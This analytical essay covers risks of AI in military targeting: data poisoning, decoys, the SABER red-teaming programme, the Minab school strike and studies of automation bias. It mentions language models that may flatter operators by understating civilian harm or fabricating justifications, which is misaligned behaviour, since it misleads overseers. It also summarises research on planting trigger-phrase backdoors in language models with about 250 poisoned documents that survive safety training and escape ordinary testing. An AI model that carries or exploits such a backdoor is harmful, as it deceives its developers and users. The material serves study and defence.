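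A long war narrows this gap. Engineers train new models on thousands of drone videos from the front, as Kunertova describes, so a force that has fought for years gets some of the feedback that a bank gets. But she says the videos show successful strikes, so they leave out targets the drones never noticed.

Commercial experience also covers only some of the software. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was testing generative AI, such as language models, against attack, but was not concentrating on the older kinds of machine learning that recognise objects on the battlefield. A military buyer can therefore learn a good deal from industry about protecting the language model in a targeting system, but much less about protecting the part that recognises objects.

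### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting false or tainted material in the data from which a model learns. Starck and his colleagues give the example of an army that knows an opponent is collecting images of its armoured vehicles. The army paints a red star on every vehicle that satellites might photograph, so the opponent's model learns that enemy armour has red stars. When war comes, the army removes the stars. It could also paint them on civilian vehicles to draw fire onto those. Developers would probably catch a trick this crude, but nobody can check by eye every detail that a model might pick up from thousands of pictures.

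One form of poisoning is a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, and then do what the attacker trained it to do. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a set percentage of the training data, which had implied that very large models were hard to poison.

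Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They gave the trained models 300 prompts ending with the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

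The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest models' 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, the share in an earlier experiment, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

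An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a training set, since developers take much of their text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical training set.

Ordinary testing can also miss a backdoor, because testers who never type the trigger can run thousands of trials without finding it. The attacker can still use the backdoor when it matters. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the models still behaved normally on prompts without the trigger.

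These were laboratory experiments with a simple attack that made models produce gibberish, which would alert any analyst. A useful military backdoor would have to do something subtler, such as leaving one kind of vehicle out of a summary, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that takes more poisoned text. Their largest models were small by current standards, and they did not check whether the backdoor survives the full training that developers give a model before release. In a separate test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also worked with text, so the figure of 250 is weak evidence of how many false pictures would spoil a set of 10,000.

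Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison rivals' training data in peacetime, using spies as well as hackers. He warns that the United States is vulnerable to the same kind of attack because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. His article is not evidence that any state has done this, but rival governments can follow the same reasoning.

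Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's software acquisition chief, said in April 2024 that she did not think the Army's data was poisoned yet, but she was less sure how to keep it clean. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, the Army had asked "probably a hundred" companies how they secure machine learning that keeps changing, and hardly any had an answer. For language models, she proposed training on verified military data inside a closed network. That would help, but Maven reportedly uses a commercial language model, and moving such a model to a closed network protects it only from later tampering, not from poisoned data in its earlier training.

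Controlling who can add or label data is probably the most useful defence for a recognition model, because a military can know where each of its 10,000 images came from. It can't do the same for billions of web pages, so the practical options there are filtering, further training on clean data and searching for backdoors. Souly and colleagues say all three need more research.

### Decoys and other deceptive inputs

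An enemy can fool a model without touching its training data by controlling what the sensors see, which researchers call an evasion attack. In a well-known laboratory case, researchers altered the colours in an image of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the panda then called it a gibbon with great confidence. That method requires control over the image itself, which an enemy would rarely have, but an enemy does control its own vehicles. Starck and his colleagues suggest that an army facing a model trained on desert camouflage could repaint its tanks for woodland.

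An opponent can also use decoys to give the software false targets. In late 2020, in the 18th Airborne Corps's first exercise with AI targeting, an algorithm found an inflatable tank on open ground at Fort Liberty in commercial satellite images. The system then passed the data to a Marine missile system, C4ISRNET reported. The exercise counted this as a success because the inflatable stood in for a real tank, but in a war, firing on a decoy would waste a missile.

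Suppose an enemy hides 100 launchers under trees and sets out 300 decoys. The detector from the earlier example marks 68 of the launchers. If it also marks half of the decoys, only 31% of the 218 objects it marks are real launchers. Its detection rate is still 68%, so a test that counts only launchers found would show no drop in performance.

A second kind of sensor helps if the same trick doesn't fool both. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph, but it has no warm engine. If an infrared sensor independently picks up 80% of real launchers and 20% of decoys, and the software lists only objects that both sensors detect, the list shrinks to about 54 launchers and 30 decoys. Nearly two-thirds of the listed objects are then real launchers, but the list leaves out 14 launchers that were detected in the photographs. Against camouflage, a force would instead list objects that either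 sensor detects, which finds more launchers but also lets in more decoys. Neither rule is best against both tricks, and the enemy can choose which trick to use.

In a 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Shaza Arif recommends using independent kinds of sensor for this reason. The enemy will try to fool them all at once, for instance by putting heaters in its decoys, but that makes each decoy more expensive. Arif also warns against expecting much from explainable AI, meaning tools that show which features led a model to its answer. They can reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a painted star, but they don't make it harder to fool.

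Developers can also test a model against known attacks before anyone uses it, as Starck and his colleagues suggest. These tests don't show how the model would perform against a method that an enemy has kept secret. An easier step is to report the model's score for each condition, lowest first. A buyer who had seen "68% under trees, 98% in the open" would have known that the enemy was likely to go under the trees.

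### Suppliers and operators

An enemy may find it easier to break into one of the many companies that contribute to a system like Maven than into the Pentagon. The DeepLearning.AI summary names seven of these companies, including Palantir, Amazon and the satellite firm Maxar, and mentions others. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the platform.

Nobody has published a rate at which this happens. For a sense of scale, suppose each feed has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being under an enemy's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 179 is compromised within the year is

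1 − 0.999¹⁷⁹ ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. One bad feed need not produce a bad target, because the software compares it with others. The comparison gives less protection if several feeds take their data from the same satellite or repeat the same rumour.

Kunertova lists hidden flaws in a vendor's components, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers) and attacks on the power supply of data centres. Stolen weights are especially useful to an enemy, who can then search at home for the conditions in which the detector performs worst, without risking any vehicles. Replacing models quickly, as Trump ordered in June, makes stolen weights out of date, but each new model also brings in new training data that the buyer hasn't inspected.

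The experts Kunertova consulted thought the most likely attacks would be blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They judged people to be the most vulnerable part of the system, followed by data and algorithms, with computing hardware the least vulnerable. Enemies can trick staff into giving up passwords, and staff who leave a task to software for long enough may lose the skill to do it. These opinions come from interviews and one workshop, and are not based on measured rates.

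An enemy can also use decoys to waste the reviewers' time. Manson says Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and can now handle 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. A staff large enough to spend half an hour on each target at the old pace would have six minutes at the new one. Every decoy on the list takes six minutes of review away from real targets, and deploying it may be a much smaller burden for the enemy than checking it is for the reviewers.

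Kunertova recommends that NATO forces keep backup ways of passing information and rehearse them. This defends against jamming, poisoned data and compromised suppliers, because a staff that can still work from maps and radio reports can switch off software it no longer trusts. The staff would then lose the speed the software was bought for, and the rehearsals take up training time that commanders may want for other things.

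### Attacking one's own systems

The usual way to find a system's worst case before an enemy does is to have a red team attack it as the enemy would. DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025 to build such a team for military AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Their results may not carry over to a battlefield, where an attack has to work despite dust, distance and camera movement.

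Some laboratory attacks will turn out to be impractical, but others may work better in combination, for example when jamming hides the effects of a decoy. DARPA says researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine them. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identifies eight places where an attacker could interfere, from the physical surroundings and the sensors to the stored data, the model and the moment it gives its answer. Tests of the model alone would leave out most of these.

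The programme plans two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Bastian scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and money the attack took, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.4, and T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the same slowdown had taken the maximum time and money, so that T and C were both 1, R would be only 1.25. The formula accounts for the time and money that attacks in the set S take, because an attack that an enemy can't afford or can't prepare in time hardly belongs in the worst case.

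SABER will not test most of what a commander's staff uses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to software that sorts or recognises things and excludes language models. The programme will run its tests on autonomous machines rather than planning tools, so its findings should apply best to the part of Maven that recognises objects and hardly at all to the part that drafts options.

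SABER is also small and slow beside the systems it is meant to protect. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for SABER work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records another award of $4.7 million that month. Maven's contract, by comparison, is worth $1.3 billion. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. If the programme's 24 months began with those awards, it will finish in early 2028, about when the Pentagon has to complete its first assessments of major AI systems. The assessors will need guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams by then, and Bastian said in 2025 that no part of the department had proper ones.

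## How bad data became a strike recommendation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war in Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It is the worst known US targeting error of the war, and it involved no decoys, jamming or poisoned data. US military records still described the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is publicly known about the error comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

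The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The Hindustan Times, summarising a UN fact-finding mission's report, gives "more than 150". Early Iranian figures ran as high as 180, but in March a journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that nobody outside the regime had confirmed them.

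### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base, and its building had once belonged to that base. Iran appears to have walled it off and turned it into a school between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Commercial satellite images show the new walls and separate entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Two Reuters reporters, Stewart and Ali, also found the school's website in an internet archive, as described in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

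At least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, called MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The correct information was therefore in the US intelligence system for almost seven years, in a place where the people drawing up target lists would not come across it.

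Reviewers looked at the building several times in those years and left the entry unchanged. A letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, a year after the image with the football pitch. Old imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because it could still have shown a school to someone looking for one. A reviewer who opens a file labelled as a naval facility and sees a walled building next to a naval base has little reason to look harder.

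A target record can go a long time without a fresh look. A former senior defense official said that specialised analysts designate buildings years in advance, and that nobody necessarily reviews an entry again until a commander considers a strike. Suppose that each listed site has a probability h of turning from military to civilian use in any given year, and that nobody updates the list. After T years, the chance that an entry is wrong is

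1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 0.5%, an illustrative figure, 3.4% of the entries are wrong after seven years and 9.5% after twenty. Some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was twenty years old. If a day's 1,000 strikes came from a list that nobody had updated for seven years, about 34 of them would be on sites that had become civilian.

### Preparing 1,000 targets

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and officials set out to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.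 Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration's demand had left less time to finalise the targets.

The military calls the steps from identifying a target to striking it the kill chain. Traditionally, these steps involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Their checks were not independent, because most of them started from the same record. If they had been independent, and each of the six groups had a 50% chance of catching an error, only one error in 64 would have gotten past all of them. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility will correctly conclude that it is a lawful target, because he checks the legal reasoning and takes the facts as given.

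Two later checks might have re-examined the facts behind the target. Human reviewers normally look over planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can send the site to software that compares old and new satellite images. The second check, target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has said publicly whether Centcom ran either check on the school.

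Civilian-harm teams had no part in the process. These teams help commanders draw up no-strike lists that include schools, report where civilians are concentrated and suggest smaller weapons, as Michigan Public (2026) explains. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Their review of strike sites was never mandatory but had become routine. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because they lacked staff and partly because officials had decided to leave them out of planning.

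It is unclear whether the old team would have caught the error. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about 50 hours each, which is feasible if the list exists a week or two ahead. It would have taken one person three months. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not claim that a review would have been enough, and a team working from MIDB alone might have read the same wrong label as everyone else. The old team's advantage was that it started with a different question: who lives and works around the target?

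### An inquiry that is nearly complete and unpublished

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military review had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it". By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

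Both chambers of Congress have put language in their draft defence bills to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to submit it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That may achieve little if the Pentagon keeps describing the investigation as ongoing, as it did in October, because the 30 days would never start.

The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and, on the same day, in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and judged this worse than negligence. An attacker must verify its targets whatever software it uses, so this finding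 doesn't depend on how well Maven worked. The report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

### What the software did

In the first days, many people blamed the chatbot, but Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude was one component of the larger Maven system. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts. On their account, the naval complex would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance by analysts and placed on a list compiled over decades. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was neither. According to the sources, analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

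In July, three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". They said this contributed directly to the strike.

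Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg in September that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. The officials could not say where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

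These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong entry got onto the list, while CNN's and Bloomberg's explain why nobody removed it. All the accounts are compatible with a human error made years earlier that passed through a fast, software-assisted process. The inquiry's sources deserve more weight than the March sources because they had seen the evidence, while the March sources spoke only weeks after the strike. But all the sources are anonymous, and people inside a command under investigation may have an interest in blaming either the tool or the analysts who supplied its data.

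The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile. If Maven is the platform with the alerts, the staff who expected warnings should have received them, and the failure was overriding them. If the alerts were on a different platform, or if they only marked a file's age and could not detect a contradiction, some staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Both failures could have occurred, affecting different people. Better software would help with the second but do little about the first.

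Consistent reporting indicates that the misclassification came from a database that people maintained and that it predated the war by years. It also indicates that the site passed through Maven, came out as a recommended strike for the first day, and was then approved by people. No published evidence shows that a model misread an image of the school or invented a reason to attack it. Maven's 60% score for recognising objects, which some coverage has mentioned alongside the strike, has little bearing on it because the building's coordinates were already on file and nobody needed software to find it.

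Maven's ranking may have moved the site up the list or only carried over a priority that planners gave to the whole naval force. Claude may have summarised documents about the site or never processed the file. The Decoder says that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", but if Albergotti's sources are right, many of those sites were on a military list long before Claude existed, so "suggested" could mean anything from discovering a target to sorting an old entry. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data, and the public still does not know.

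It also seems to have been unclear which organisation was responsible for checking the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but that users' understanding of a tool often differs from its contract. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, pointed to the thorough work of its assigned analysts. Palantir had former senior officers working inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so they could presumably have corrected the misunderstanding if it had come up. Users who see more than 150 sources of data combined on one screen may also assume that someone has compared those sources with one another.

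### How speed spreads an old error

Let n be the number of targets, s the share of records that are out of date and c the share of those that reviewers catch. The expected number of wrong strikes is

n × s × (1 − c)

If s is 3.4%, as in the seven-year example, a staff that prepares 200 targets and catches 80% of the bad records will strike about 1.4 wrong sites. A staff that prepares 1,000 targets and, with less time for each, catches only 40% will strike about 20. Wrong strikes rise 15-fold because there are five times as many targets and three times the share of errors gets through. The software added no errors of its own, since s is the same in both cases.

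Faster software can therefore make an existing error much more harmful without adding a new one. Preparing a target list, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Ahead of the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes. Someone who spends an hour on a file may notice a detail unrelated to the task, such as a football pitch on a naval base, but is less likely to do so in a few minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily lead to "outsized problems".

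The hours Maven saved were not set aside for verification, however, and slow reviews had also failed, even though reviewers had years to compare the building with a recent photograph. More time at Minab would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. The United States made grave identification errors well before it had such tools. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

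If software does several hours of sorting in a few minutes, staff can use the time saved to check doubtful entries. The administration's order filled that time with more targets instead. On this reading, the deadline removed the review and the software made the deadline achievable, since a command that needed hours of staff work for each list would have struggled to finish so many at once. Changing only the software would leave the pressure of the deadline in place.

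People also stop checking because they trust a machine's recommendations more than they should, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments. Bloomberg's sources describe something similar at Centcom but do not say how many staff behaved this way.

### Counting targets

Feldstein's broader criticism is that the military used these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders then "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The number of targets struck is easy to count and rises every day, but it is much harder to measure whether the strikes are bringing a government closer to its aims, and targeting software is not designed to measure this.

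By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". But in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A war can drag on for political reasons even if every strike hits its intended target, so this does not show that the software chose badly. But the running total would have looked the same whether the software chose well or badly, so no one could have learned from it that the campaign was falling short.

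The first day's total of targets struck presumably included the Minab school. A school that a commander believed to be a naval facility adds one to such a total, which stays the same when he learns otherwise. Counting targets may also encourage weaker choices as a campaign continues. If planners strike the most important and best-documented sites first, later targets will tend to be less important and have less evidence behind them, but a command that wants to keep up its daily number has a reason to accept them.

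An attacker has a reasonable case for striking many targets in the opening hours. To stop an opponent from responding, it has to hit many launchers, radars and headquarters at nearly the same time, because a slower attack would give the opponent time to move or fire what remained. This argument applies to forces that can move or shoot, and is weaker for a fixed building that had been listed for years, where waiting a day for a new photograph would probably have made little military difference.

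Lewis would rather have militaries measure what happens after a strike. Otherwise, he argues, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, so information about the error was available early. The Straits Times reports further civilian-casualty incidents in the following months, but it is unclear whether any had the same cause.

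### Whether AI could have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. A closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

Such a check seems practical. If it found 90% of the 34 outdated sites in the earlier example and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 966, it would produce about 31 useful warnings and 48 false ones. At half an hour each, analysts could review all 79 in about 40 hours, or one day's work for five people. Reviewing all 1,000 targets to the same depth would take 500 hours. These rates are invented, but the check would still save a lot of time if they were much worse. Software that sorts records by how doubtful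 they are would use the machine's speed to give analysts more time for review.

The check looks easier in hindsight than it would have been, because everyone now knows which building to search for. Some bases contain schools, clinics and homes, so a mismatch would more often require further legal and factual inquiry than settle the question. An opponent who knew about the check could also label a barracks as a school on a public map, and if that happened often, analysts would dismiss the warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the target-development platform was already giving warnings, and officials disregarded them to save time.

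After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, which is one possible model for a safeguard. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for their number or severity, or for how many it missed. Palantir built the function quickly after the strike, which suggests that it had been missing less because it was technically difficult than because the customer had not asked for it. Lewis says that militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

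## Why people accept the machine's answer

Some of the Centcom staff who prepared the first strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, so they relied on it for a check they might otherwise have made themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person can make an error of commission, by acting on a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, by doing nothing because the machine raised no alert. If the officials' account is right, the Centcom staff made an error of omission.

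Other problems can also lead people to approve a wrong answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing view. An analyst who already suspects that a warehouse holds missiles will too easily believe either software or a colleague that agrees with him. Long reliance on software can also slowly erode people's skills until they cannot tell good advice from bad.

Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A commander who tells his staff to be more suspicious of the software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so it matters which of the two they are prone to.

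### How approval becomes a formality

Approval can become a formality without anyone deciding to stop checking. An officer who opens a target file sees a site, a label, a confidence score and a few reports that support the label, but may not see the reports that didn't fit. The officer can judge whether the file is consistent, and it usually will be, because the software selected the reports that fit the label.

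The officer also has little time, and experience gives him little reason to use it for checking. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, an officer who approves everything is right 99 times in 100, and he may never hear about the error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore lead to worse checking. Suppose one program gets 50 targets in 1,000 wrong and wary reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. A better program gets only 10 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 10%, which leaves nine. The better program makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number of wrong strikes falls only by about half.

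Often the officer can't check the reasoning either. A recognition model produces a score without an explanation. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can state wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept mistaken recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say a model may also give operators the answer they seem to want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer may take such an estimate as independent support for his own view.

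Finally, refusing can cost the officer something personally. If he refuses a good target, it may escape, and his superiors will know who let it go. If he approves a bad one, he shares the blame with the software, the analysts and the commander, and the mistake may never come to light. Let q be his estimate of the chance that a target is wrong. Let A be the personal cost of a wrong approval that comes to light, d the chance that it does, and R the cost of a wrong refusal. An officer who thought only of himself would refuse when

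q × d × A > (1 − q) × R

which is the same as

q > R / (d × A + R)

Suppose an officer would be punished ten times as severely for approving a strike on a wrong target as for refusing a valid one. If he weighs only his own punishment and every mistaken strike comes to light, he refuses whenever he puts the chance of error above 9%. If only one in five comes to light, he refuses only above 33%. Most officers also care about the people who would die, so they refuse at a lower chance of error. An army can raise the threshold without giving an order by investigating few of its strikes.

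Even an officer who checks every file well determines only whether each site is a lawful target. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes because they can't attack them all. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem worry that this capacity will erode restraint even if every strike is legal. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky grants that a state in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without the software.

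### Testing the public and army cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias on a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

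In most rounds, participants then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. In the other rounds, they kept their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. The main measure was how often people changed their answer after receiving advice.

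People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

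But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so deferring to an adviser with "extensive testing" was sensible for many of them. The curve measures reliance on AI, but identifying excessive reliance requires comparing cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 officer cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, anyone could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. When they had AI advice in these rounds, the civilians switched to a wrong answer because of it 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting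 for differences between the groups, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis covers 516.

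It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They get training in AI and in high-stakes decisions, but they were also much better at recognising aircraft (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians), and they did the task three years later. Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have shown that training caused the difference. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, which Kahn and colleagues read as a sign of good calibration. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier's claim of extensive testing could raise an officer's trust in the same way, whether or not the claim was true.

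Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, the kind Centcom's staff reportedly made, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice.

### Soldiers who distrusted the software

The largest of the recent studies with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features, which showed some of the data behind a recommendation, reduced the aversion.

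Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the gap disappeared when participants received more detail. He found no evidence of automation bias, but says this is a single study with clear limitations.

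This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust software more than they trust each other, but weaker evidence about whether they catch errors. If soldiers approved 70% of wrong targets from a human officer and 60% from software, the experimenters would correctly report algorithm aversion, even though the soldiers would still approve most of the software's wrong targets. Participants also knew that nobody would die and that researchers were watching, whereas a targeting staff works with the same tool for months under pressure from superiors.

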